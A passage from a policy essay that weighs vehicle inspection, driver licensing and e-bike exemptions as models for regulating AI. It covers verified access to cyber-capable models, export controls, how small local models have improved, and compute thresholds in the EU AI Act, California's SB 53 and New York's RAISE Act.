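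| Place and period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama, 1975–76 | 8,494 inspected vehicles and 30,089 others | 9.1% fewer crashes among inspected vehicles |
| New Zealand, 1980–84 | Crashes by number of weeks since the last inspection | Crash rate rose as the weeks passed |
| Norway, 1986–90 | Random assignment to yearly inspection, one inspection or none | No significant difference |
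| Auckland, 1998–99 | 571 drivers in hospital after a crash and 588 other drivers | Odds of having no valid certificate 2.67 times as high among those in hospital |
| Norway, 1998–2005 | 253,098 cars before and after one, two or three inspections | Crash rate 2.6% to 8.4% higher after inspection, significant only for two inspections |
| New Zealand, 2003–09 | Six-monthly and yearly inspection | 8% fewer crashes with six-monthly inspection |
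| United States, 1975–2018 | States with and without inspections | 2.8% fewer deaths per 100,000 vehicles with inspections |
| New Jersey, 2000–15 | New Jersey and similar states that kept inspections | No significant increase in deaths after inspections ended |

The Norwegian experiment of 1986–90 deserves the most weight, because it is the only one that assigned cars at random. Researchers assigned 46,000 cars to an inspection every year, 46,000 to one inspection in three years, and 112,000 to none. With groups this large, careful owners should be about equally common in each. The groups had similar crash rates. But Norwegian officials were also stopping up to 20 per cent of all vehicles each year for roadside checks, so the experiment shows what periodic inspection adds to those checks, and perhaps not what it would achieve alone.

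Most of the other designs can't separate the effect of inspection from differences between drivers who have their cars inspected and those who don't. Inspection was voluntary in the Alabama study, so careful owners may have been more likely to choose it. In Auckland, drivers without a valid certificate may have been careless in other ways, and Martín-delosReyes and colleagues think an effect as large as the one found there is implausible. They conclude that inspection may slightly reduce crashes, but that nobody has established that it does.

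New Jersey ended its inspections in 2010. Hoagland and Woolley compared it with a "synthetic New Jersey", a weighted average of states that had kept inspections, chosen to match New Jersey's earlier record. For yearly deaths from vehicle failure, the average was about 41 per cent Massachusetts, 32 per cent Virginia and 26 per cent Rhode Island. After 2010 the real state did no worse than the synthetic one. The researchers repeated the calculation for 15 other states as if each had ended inspections, and New Jersey's differences were well within the range expected by chance. Deaths from vehicle failure are rare, so the study could have missed a small effect. The Associated Press (2014) likewise reported that vehicle malfunctions accounted for roughly 2 per cent of all New Jersey crashes both before and after the change, which the state had made to save about $12 million a year.

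Acharya and colleagues analysed the national data and reached the opposite conclusion. Their estimate of 2.8 per cent fewer deaths has a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 5.6 per cent, so at the more usual 95 per cent level the interval would include no effect. The estimate is also large, given that, according to GAO, failed vehicle parts are a factor in about 2 to 7 per cent of US crashes. If deaths follow the same pattern, inspections would have to prevent at least two-fifths of those caused by faulty vehicles. Acharya and colleagues reply that police often fail to record such faults, which is possible. The inspection industry also has an interest in their result. CITA's *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* discloses that CITA, the industry's international body, partly supported the study.

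Inspectors do find faults. In Pennsylvania, more than 529,000 vehicles failed in 2014 and then passed after repairs. The later Norwegian study found that cars with faults had more crashes and that inspections greatly reduced the number of faults, yet crashes did not fall. Perhaps drivers took more risks once they believed their cars were safe. Or perhaps people who neglect their cars also drive badly, and repairs would not improve their driving.

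Both explanations could apply to AI. A hospital might supervise a model less carefully because it had passed an official test, and a developer careless enough to fail the test might also be careless in ways the test doesn't cover. The number of faults testers find is therefore poor evidence that testing prevents harm. Supporters of an AI testing scheme should measure whether accidents and attacks become less common, or at least whether evaluators' warnings turn out to be correct.

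Many US states have stopped inspecting cars. In the mid-1970s, when the federal government could withhold highway money from states that refused, 31 states and Washington, DC had programmes. GAO counted 16 states with programmes in July 2015. New Hampshire's legislature ended its programme from 31 January 2026, but the inspections were part of the state's plan for complying with the federal Clean Air Act. The company that ran inspections for the state sued. The state stopped them despite a court order, at the risk of a federal fine (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). *New Hampshire Cleared to Stop Enforcing Car Inspections Program* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that an appeals court paused the order in April. The dispute gives some support to fears about "a DMV for AI", because a testing scheme can create businesses and legal duties that make it hard to end, whether or not it works. A law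 that expired after a few years unless legislators renewed it would reduce that risk.

The mixed results of vehicle inspections don't show that testing AI models would fail. Vehicle faults cause a small share of crashes, and each crash harms few people, so even a perfect inspection could prevent only limited harm. A pre-release test that stopped one model from enabling a pandemic could justify decades of expense. But that depends on how likely such a model is and whether the test would detect it, and the popularity of car inspections isn't evidence about either.

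Requirements for new cars have a better record than inspections of old ones. Acharya and colleagues cite research showing that mandatory standards for new vehicles, such as airbags and crash tests, significantly lowered the rate of road deaths. These standards apply before sale, and a rule for open-weight models likewise has the best chance of working before release. But American carmakers certify their own compliance, so the research supports good safety standards, not government approval specifically. There are not yet standards of that quality for AI developers.

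## Licensing users as drivers are licensed

States license drivers as well as approving vehicles, because a car that passes every test is still dangerous if the driver can't drive. The AI counterpart is licensing the people who use a model.

A driving licence serves three purposes. It certifies that the holder has passed a test of competence. It identifies the holder, so that the police can connect a driver with a record. And a court or licensing authority can take it away from someone who drives dangerously. A licence for AI users could serve any of these purposes without the others, and they are not equally useful against misuse.

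### Accident and intent

Most drivers who hurt people do so by accident. They misjudge a bend, drive too fast in the rain or look at a phone. Lessons and tests prevent some of these mistakes. Some harm from AI is also accidental, as when an office worker lets a model delete files without checking which ones. A short course might prevent some of this harm.

The most serious fears about open-weight models concern people who intend to do harm, and a test of skill can't detect intent. A driving test can't identify someone who will later drive into a crowd. Similarly, someone planning a cyberattack could pass an exam on the safe use of AI, perhaps with better marks than most people.

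Identifying users and removing those who misuse a model are more useful here. People may hesitate to ask for help with a crime under their own names, and identification makes it harder for a banned person to open another account. But both measures usually take effect only after someone has done something suspicious, which is too late if the first attack is a catastrophe. Gun laws are a closer model than driving laws in this respect because many countries check a buyer's criminal record before the sale, though these checks miss attackers who have no record.

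### The proposal for an "AI driver's licence"

One proposal for an "AI driver's licence", made when GPT-4o was among the leading models, would require a licence for anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system. Companies that provide such systems would have to check that their customers had one. Users and companies that broke the rule would face penalties.

An international body such as the standards organisation ISO would set the requirements. Independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit both them and the AI companies. Applicants would take an online course in ethics and safe use, then an exam, and the two together might take five to twelve hours. A single permanent licence would cover every advanced system, although the proposal allows for an expiry date if models change too quickly.

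Malicious use is among the main risks that the licence is meant to reduce, yet the proposal leaves out background checks because they would be slow, expensive and unpopular. The licence would therefore address mistakes, as a driving licence does, but without the checks on intent that a gun licence involves. Competition between issuers is another weakness. According to the proposal, the cheapest and most convenient licences would be the most successful, but an issuer can also attract customers by making its exam easy.

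It would define advanced systems as those in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. That category depends largely on what a system is for, so it can include software that ranks job applicants but may exclude a general model that is good at hacking.

The proposal's supporters acknowledge that licensing has sometimes driven large parts of an industry into the black market. They also worry that users would turn to AI systems provided abroad, and they want low fees and international cooperation to make this less tempting. Open-weight models make the problem worse because an unlicensed user wouldn't need a black-market dealer. The model file is free and may already be on the user's computer.

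### Verified access to closed models

AI companies already run something close to a user licence for advanced hacking tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed verification checks. OpenAI defended its wider programme in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), arguing that attackers will not wait and that trusted defenders need good tools before criminals get them.

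*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two levels of access that OpenAI had by August. Daybreak Blue lets approved defenders use general models with fewer safeguards, for work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research, including writing attacks to prove that a vulnerability is real. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal statements from them. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that protects an account from thieves.

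GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through the higher access level, Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent of OpenAI's own set of advanced hacking requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2 per cent with Blue access and 1.5 per cent with its ordinary safeguards. A company can therefore restrict one group of abilities without requiring a licence for everything else a model does.

Anthropic's scheme has three levels, according to the company's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

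- Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations. Individuals have to show government-issued photo identification and may have to take a live selfie.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. They have to confirm that they carry out background checks, and can offer staff members' professional certificates as part of their evidence. By default up to 75 people in an organisation can have this access.
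- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and approves up to 25 users.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Under the scheme, the company therefore identifies people, can exclude them later and, at the middle level, considers their competence. Unlike driver licensing, the scheme also takes purpose into account. Applicants have to describe the work they want to do, and in-house testing teams have to confirm that somebody with authority over the target system approves each test. This is better evidence of intent than an exam. A determined liar could still get through, but the company may notice them later through monitoring.

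### The American limits of June 2026

The US government's June order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used a much cruder test, nationality, and applied even to foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

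The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so American users lost access too. Checking the people who logged in might not have been enough, because many companies had built the models into their own software. National Law Review warns that a foreign employee could use a restricted model indirectly through such a tool.

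On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models four days later.

Nationality is a poor guide to intent. The order excluded foreign security researchers, but an American criminal would have met its condition. The order may also have given very little protection. The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is correct, foreign users could have got the same help elsewhere.

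### Why the gate disappears after a download

Each of these arrangements works because a provider stands between the user and the model, as nobody does once the user has downloaded it.

The companies' rules show how much they rely on this position. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its more permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't keep, or who reach the models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they are doing. OpenAI also lets approved security firms use its models on behalf of clients. The access stays with the firm, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

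A government could require hosting sites to check for a licence before each download. But a licensed user could copy the file for an unlicensed friend, and the model would work equally well. Withdrawing the licence later wouldn't remove the file. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already carries thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed.

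Cloud firms, rather than developers, could check users' licences for the largest open-weight models, but people with enough hardware of their own would avoid this check too.

### Widening access in steps

Graduated driver licensing lifts restrictions on new drivers in stages. Typically, a learner first drives with an experienced adult in the car. The next stage allows driving alone, but not late at night or with several young passengers. A full licence follows after some months or years, often only if the driver has committed no serious offence. The early restrictions let beginners gain experience where their mistakes are less likely to kill someone.

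Researchers have generally found that the youngest drivers have fewer crashes under these schemes, partly because they drive less. The effect on older teenagers is less certain. In some American studies, 18-year-olds had more fatal crashes under the schemes, possibly because they had had less practice or because some waited to get a licence until the restrictions no longer applied to them.

OpenAI's plan for access to hacking models has a similar structure. It has "graduated tiers", and OpenAI wants stronger vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can limit a person's use, move them to a lower tier or end their access. Anthropic has also widened access gradually. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that vetted defenders would get broader hacking abilities on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet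 models first, and on Mythos-class models later. By October 2026, individuals could apply for verified access that included Mythos, six months after Anthropic limited it to about 40 organisations.

The evidence from driving partly supports this approach, because it shows that restricting beginners at first can reduce harm without excluding them permanently. But that evidence concerns people who become safer with practice, whereas a patient attacker can behave well at the lower levels and attack after reaching the highest one. For AI, the better reason to widen access in steps is that the developer learns about the model. If the first hundred users find a dangerous ability, the developer can stop before giving access to the next thousand.

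This reasoning also applies to open-weight models before publication, as in Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. But a licensing authority can return a driver to an earlier stage, while a developer can't do the same with users after publishing the weights.

### What a licence would cost honest users

A driving licence identifies its holder without recording every journey, but a licensing scheme for AI users could detect misuse only if someone monitored what they did. Anthropic generally keeps the data of everyone in its verification programme for this purpose, though some organisations are exempt. Security professionals may accept that for a few sensitive tasks. If everyone needed a licence, providers could end up with named records of people's questions about illness, debt or politics.

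Licensing also excludes people. Anthropic doesn't offer its programme on the free version of Claude, and individuals can get only the lowest level. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. These requirements are a sensible way to identify professionals, but a student who wants to become one may meet none of them. OpenAI is more generous and admits approved individuals at both of its levels, but they still need authorised work to do. Learner drivers, by contrast, can practise on real roads before they have any qualification.

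A general licence would impose a much larger burden. If 10 million people each spent five to twelve hours on the course and exam, the total would be 50 to 120 million hours. The burden would be heaviest for people with little free time, a poor internet connection or no identity documents.

Licensing users also raises an objection of principle, because people use language models largely to ask questions, read explanations and draft text, and free societies don't normally require a permit for reading or writing. An exam in "ethics" would let whoever set the questions influence who may use a common writing tool. Driving is different because every journey exposes other people to physical danger. In the United States, a general licence could also conflict with constitutional protection of speech.

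### A licence for the most dangerous capabilities

Supporters of licensing can answer most of these objections by making the licence narrow. Özcan and colleagues suggest that in future some model weights might be available only to verified users, for approved purposes in high-stakes fields. They compare this with restricted access to medical databases. Everyone else could still use ordinary models without permission.

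An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose ten people want to use a model for an attack, and a background check would refuse six of them but also wrongly refuse 1 per cent of honest applicants.

| | Licence for every user | Licence for advanced hacking only |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Attackers among them | 10 | 10 |
| Attackers refused | 6 | 6 |
| Honest applicants refused | About 100,000 | About 200 |

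The narrow licence stops the same number of attackers but refuses only about one five-hundredth as many honest people. It works only if attackers can't get the same ability without a licence. For some kinds of hacking they already can, because anyone can download GLM-5.3, the model that turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

For abilities that nobody has yet published, much depends on whether licence holders receive the weights or only access through a provider. Weights that go only to selected people are not open in the usual sense, but a single leak would make them so. Suppose that each of 20,000 licence holders has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the file in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 86 per cent:

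1 − 0.9999<sup>20,000</sup> ≈ 0.86.

With 100 holders it would be about 1 per cent. A few well-protected laboratories might hold such weights safely, but thousands of hospitals, security firms and independent researchers would have to use the model through a provider.

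## The case for leaving small local models free

No provider can check a licence or watch for misuse when a model runs on its user's own computer. Supporters of the middle position think this is acceptable for small models, even if governments eventually restrict the largest ones.

Local models keep data on the user's own machine, which helps lawyers, hospitals and banks. Mishcon de Reya considers open weights important for privileged legal material, research that must be reproducible, and work that may need an audit trail for a regulator or a court. A local model also works on a ship or in a village without a reliable connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. In other countries, a small model on ordinary hardware may be the only one that an institution can run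 for itself. Students can also take a small model apart, retrain it and break it without asking permission or paying for each attempt.

Small models also seem to add little danger today, because someone planning a serious attack would prefer a larger open-weight model, which is better and equally free to download. But if a government managed to restrict the larger models, the best small model might become the most useful tool an attacker could get, and it would then add more danger. Supporters of the middle position therefore have to show that small models are fairly harmless in themselves.

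Policing small models would also be very intrusive. An 8-billion-parameter model is a file about the size of a film and fits on a memory stick. Gomes notes that programs like Ollama and LM Studio let people run models on consumer hardware, without the monitoring that cloud services make possible. Gomes would build checks into AI chips instead, but accepts that this raises questions about civil liberties. Checks in personal computers, unlike those in companies' data centres, would monitor millions of households to find a few criminals.

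### What fits on which computer

A byte is eight bits, so the memory needed for a model's weights at 4 bits each is:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × 4 ÷ 8.

| Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Computer that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | A workstation or a very expensive laptop |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1.4 TB | One or more data-centre servers |

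Real files are somewhat larger, partly because people usually store the most sensitive weights with more bits. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, puts a 70-billion-parameter model at about 40 gigabytes. Yotta Labs (2026) gives 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3's published weights. The computer also needs memory for the text the model is working on.

Hardly anyone has the hardware at home to run K3, though sellers of computing power disagree about the minimum. Vast.ai claims that one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors is enough. Yotta Labs says the realistic minimum is several linked servers, but its calculation assumes processors with less memory than the B300.

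What counts as a local model keeps changing. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and would take up 142 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, more than the 128 gigabytes of memory in the best-equipped MacBook Pro. A programmer reduced the file to 80.8 gigabytes by storing most of the weights at about 2 bits each, and the model now runs on that laptop. A law that exempted "local" models would have to specify which kinds of computer count as local.

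### Electric bicycles and private land

Vehicle law has long exempted machines that can do little damage. The European Union's Regulation 168/2013, which covers the approval of mopeds and motorcycles, leaves out electric bicycles if the motor has a continuous power of no more than 250 watts, helps only while the rider pedals, and cuts out before the bicycle reaches 25 kilometres an hour. Britain has similar limits, and people aged 14 or over can ride such a bicycle there without a licence, registration or insurance. US federal law treats an electric bicycle as a consumer product rather than a motor vehicle if the motor has less than 750 watts and can't push the bicycle to 20 miles an hour by itself.

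The American power limit for electric bicycles is three times the European one, so an exemption can be useful without agreement on the exact number. Power and speed are also good measures of danger. A bicycle and rider weighing 100 kilograms at 25 kilometres an hour have about 1/240 of the kinetic energy of a 1.5-tonne car at 100 kilometres an hour, and that ratio will be the same in ten years.

A model's number of parameters has no fixed relation to how dangerous it is. A model with 8 billion parameters can do far more now than one of the same size could in 2023, and it can do more still with better tools or more time to work on a problem. Someone can also retrain a small model for hacking at home without anyone outside noticing. People can modify electric bicycles to go faster, but a modified bicycle loses its exemption from licensing, and the police can see how fast it is going.

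Vehicle law also treats private land differently from public roads. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, the requirements for a driving licence and an MOT certificate apply on roads, including private ones that the public can use. An unlicensed teenager can therefore drive an untested car around a closed field, where few other people are at risk. An owner who declares that a car is being kept off the road doesn't have to tax or insure it.

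Using a model on a private computer is like driving on private land, as long as the output stays there. Someone who uses a local model to sort family letters puts nobody else at risk. But a model that sends 100,000 fraudulent emails or probes a hospital's network affects people far away. The comparison supports freedom to own and use a model privately, but not freedom to harm others with it. Fraud and unauthorised access to computers are already crimes, whatever tools the criminal uses.

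The comparison with driving works poorly for biological weapons, because a user could read a local model's instructions on the screen and go to a laboratory without sending anything suspicious over the network.

Radio law may offer a closer comparison than the rules for driving on private land. Governments require a licence for powerful transmitters, even in private gardens, because their signals travel beyond the property, but not for weak ones such as Wi-Fi routers. The requirement depends on how far the effects reach, which is an argument for basing an AI exemption on what a model can do instead of where it runs.

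### How capability reaches smaller computers

The main objection to exempting small models is that they keep improving. Epoch AI last measured this in August 2025 and found that a single top gaming processor, for less than $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of its time, had scored 75 per cent in December 2024.

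Epoch AI warns that the lag may be longer in real use because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. One practitioner's forecast also suggests a longer lag. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a single gaming processor to match GLM-5.2's capability in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier, so the total lag would be around two years.

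Even the slower estimate is fast compared with the time legislators usually need to revise a law. In May 2024 the best open-weight model that a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory could run was Llama 3 70B, according to the article on Hugging Face. It scores 10 on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability. Two years later Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and needed only 15 gigabytes. These scores come from full-precision versions run on servers, and a 4-bit copy typically loses 1 to 3 points. The improvement is large however the scores are interpreted, but the index doesn't support the article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, because a score of 46 doesn't mean that a model is 4.6 times as intelligent as one that scores 10.

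Better training is a major cause. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured it with a quantity they call capability density:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model has.

A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly twelvefold in a year. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) looked at more than 5,000 models and found that the size needed for a competitive score had fallen more than tenfold in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach the same capability also falls about sixfold each year.

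Distillation probably helps too, though the evidence is mixed. Xiao and colleagues found that models shrunk by distillation or pruning, which removes parts of a network, usually had a lower density than the originals. In a later, more favourable example, DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on outputs from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. In Epoch AI's data, the new version scored 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47 per cent for Alibaba's own version of the same size.

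Quantisation lets a given computer hold a larger model. Some large models, like Kimi K3, run faster because they use only part of the network for each word. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time. On a recent MacBook Pro it produces 40 to 60 tokens a second, compared with 8 to 12 for a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights.

These trends are a serious problem for a fixed size limit. Suppose a law exempts every model below 30 billion parameters, and the size needed for a given level of performance keeps falling tenfold a year. Matching Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take 280 billion in a year and 28 billion in two years. The unchanged law would then exempt a model as good as K3. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) also predicts that the advantage of very large models will shrink, so limits on total computation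 may not stop frontier capability from spreading everywhere.

### Harm that small models can already do

Small models can already assist with some crimes. Puri, of the research organisation RAND, split past campaigns into tasks, such as writing posts or cloning a voice, and estimated how much computing power models below 30 billion parameters would need to do them. The campaigns included automated disinformation around the Brexit vote and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. Consumer hardware was enough for nearly all of them. Ten V100s, old Nvidia processors that people can buy second-hand, would provide more computing power than even the highest estimates required.

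The simulation shows that a computer could produce the material fast enough, but not that the material would fool anyone. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proven models this small are good enough, but cites a 2025 experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

Puri concludes that governments need new ways to deal with small models, but explains why lowering a limit on computing power would be a bad approach. Ordinary uses, such as predicting the structure of proteins or transcribing customer service calls, needed more computing power than any of the simulated campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop fraudsters would block these uses first.

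Exempting small models therefore means tolerating some crime that they make easier. This is reasonable if banks, websites and the police can limit the crimes in other ways, as they can with much fraud. It is harder to accept for synthetic sexual images of children, which people can already make on private computers, and the law has to rely on punishing those who make or share them. If small models could help cause a pandemic, exempting them would be far too dangerous.

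### Why knowledge is harder to shrink

Small models may take longer to gain some abilities than the general trend suggests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) distinguishes reasoning from factual knowledge. A better-trained model can store a general method of reasoning in fewer parameters, but it can't deduce the year a particular bridge opened, so it has to store that fact, look it up or do without it.

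Li wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and used them to compare 100 open-weight models with known release dates. If knowledge had become more compact at the same rate as reasoning, models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from no gain.

This may matter more for biology than for hacking. Laboratory work depends on many specific facts about materials and methods, while a model used for hacking can examine the target's code and reason about it. If so, small models could become dangerous for hacking well before they become useful for making a biological weapon. But Li's questions covered general subjects such as researchers, institutions and places, so applying the results to laboratory biology is an inference.

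Users and developers can also make up for a small model's limited knowledge. Users can supply scientific papers, which partly defeated the filtering of training data in the 2025 experiments. A developer could also train the model mainly on one subject. Research that Li cites suggests that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter, so one with 8 billion parameters has room for 2 to 4 gigabytes of facts. That is a lot of space for one subject, though not for general knowledge.

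### Renting a larger computer

Someone with a modest computer can still run a large model by renting a server. Vast.ai rents out the kind that Kimi K3 needs, and customers pay only for the computing they use. A law that exempted small models because large ones were too expensive for ordinary criminals would therefore be based on a mistake.

Unlike running a model on a personal computer, renting a server involves a company that takes the customer's payment and can ask questions, refuse service or close the account, though it may see little of what the customer does with the machine. The strongest reasons for exempting local models, privacy and the need to avoid searching people's homes, apply less to a rented server. A law could therefore exempt models on personal computers without exempting the same activity in a data centre.

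One copy of a small model on a laptop can write a limited number of emails a day, but a criminal could rent hundreds of processors and run thousands of copies. An exemption based only on model size would cover every copy.

### Basing the exemption on capability

One way to address the problem of size is to exempt models based on what they can do. Anthropic's proposal would require tests only for sufficiently capable models. Under this approach, a small model would lose its exemption if it turned out to be good at writing attacks, while a large model that could only translate poetry would stay exempt.

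But someone has to measure the capability, and Hugging Face already hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, which is too many for any authority to test. Size could still serve as a simple first filter. The law could presume that models below a certain size are harmless, while an authority regularly tested the strongest few of them. If the best general models passed, most of the others would probably be harmless too. The authority would need to look separately for small models trained for a dangerous speciality, because these might do badly on general tests.

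Regular review would help only if it was frequent. With a lag of 6 to 12 months, a review every three years would miss several generations of models. The authority also couldn't simply keep lowering the size limit. If the size needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, a limit of 30 billion parameters would have to drop to 3 billion after one year and 300 million after two. By then it would cover models that millions of people had already downloaded legally.

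In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes between tracking the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. The frontier needs ever more computing power, so a government can track it by watching a small number of huge data centres. A fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year, so a government that wants to contain it has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Small models have no equivalent constraint, since nearly everyone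 has a computer.

Toner proposes instead treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", much as AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Governments could use this time to stockpile protective equipment and help operators of power and water systems improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that society should also reduce the harm a given amount of spread would cause.

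This approach suits small models because they usually acquire an ability after large open-weight models do. Defenders therefore have more time before an ability reaches laptops than before it reaches rented servers, although even a year would be short for biological defences. Toner accepts that the buffer could be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already released much better at hacking.

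Toner also supports limited efforts to delay the spread of new abilities. For small models, the least intrusive delay would apply to developers before publication. If tests showed that a new model could help a novice cause mass deaths, an authority could block its release without inspecting anyone's computer, even if the model fitted on a phone. Models that people had already downloaded legally would stay unrestricted. The protection would be incomplete, because developers abroad might publish something similar, and searching private laptops would not prevent that either.

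## Where the line between dangerous and harmless capability might lie

An authority that blocks only a few models before publication needs a way to decide which ones. It could judge a model by the computation used to train it, what it can do in tests, how far it trails the best models, or how much risk its release would add. These measures often give conflicting results for the same model, and developers can exploit weaknesses in all of them.

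### Training compute

A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a model is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's output. It performs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about:

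6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the two compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. A model trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk", for example to public health or security.

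California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (amended text, New York State Senate) each set one threshold, at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The two acts have nearly the same definitions, but New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold in FLOP | Main duties above it | Treatment of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
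| EU AI Act | 10<sup>23</sup> | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | Exempt from some duties |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Evaluating and reducing serious risks, reporting incidents, cybersecurity | Same duties as closed models |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Publishing information about the model, reporting serious incidents | No exception in the definitions |
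| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Similar to California's | Exceptions for some academic research, but not for open weights |

The 8-billion-parameter model used about seven times as much computation as the EU's lower threshold. It would need roughly 14 times as much as it used to reach the EU's upper threshold, and 139 times as much to reach the American one.

The EU exempts an open-weight model from some rules only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute it and the developer doesn't charge for it. The developer then needn't keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply it to companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU also needn't appoint a representative there. Developers must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of training data, and the exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk.

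The two American laws apply when a developer "deploys" a model, which includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. But developers don't need approval for the model itself before they publish it. None of the three laws sets a lower threshold for open weights, although their release can't be undone.

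Legislators have good practical reasons to use compute thresholds. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year. SB 53 requires it to consider whether developers can find out before training if the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A compute threshold does fairly well on all three, whereas no one can test a model's capabilities before it is trained.

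### What a compute threshold misses

The rule of thumb counts only the parameters that work on each token. Suppose a developer trains a model with two trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. If 100 billion parameters work on each token, the training takes 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, well above the EU's upper threshold. If only 40 billion do, it takes 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just below the threshold. The second model may be less capable, but not necessarily, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation.

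A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a capability that once took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP will take about 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> two years later. That is less than the computation used to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the example.

Distillation has a similar effect, because the developer of the imitating model doesn't have to repeat the computation that produced the original. According to a client alert on JD Supra, the first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the amended definition has no such clause. Both American laws count a developer's later fine-tuning towards the total, so a company can't avoid the threshold by dividing its training into stages.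 But this doesn't add the computation a rival used to train the model being imitated.

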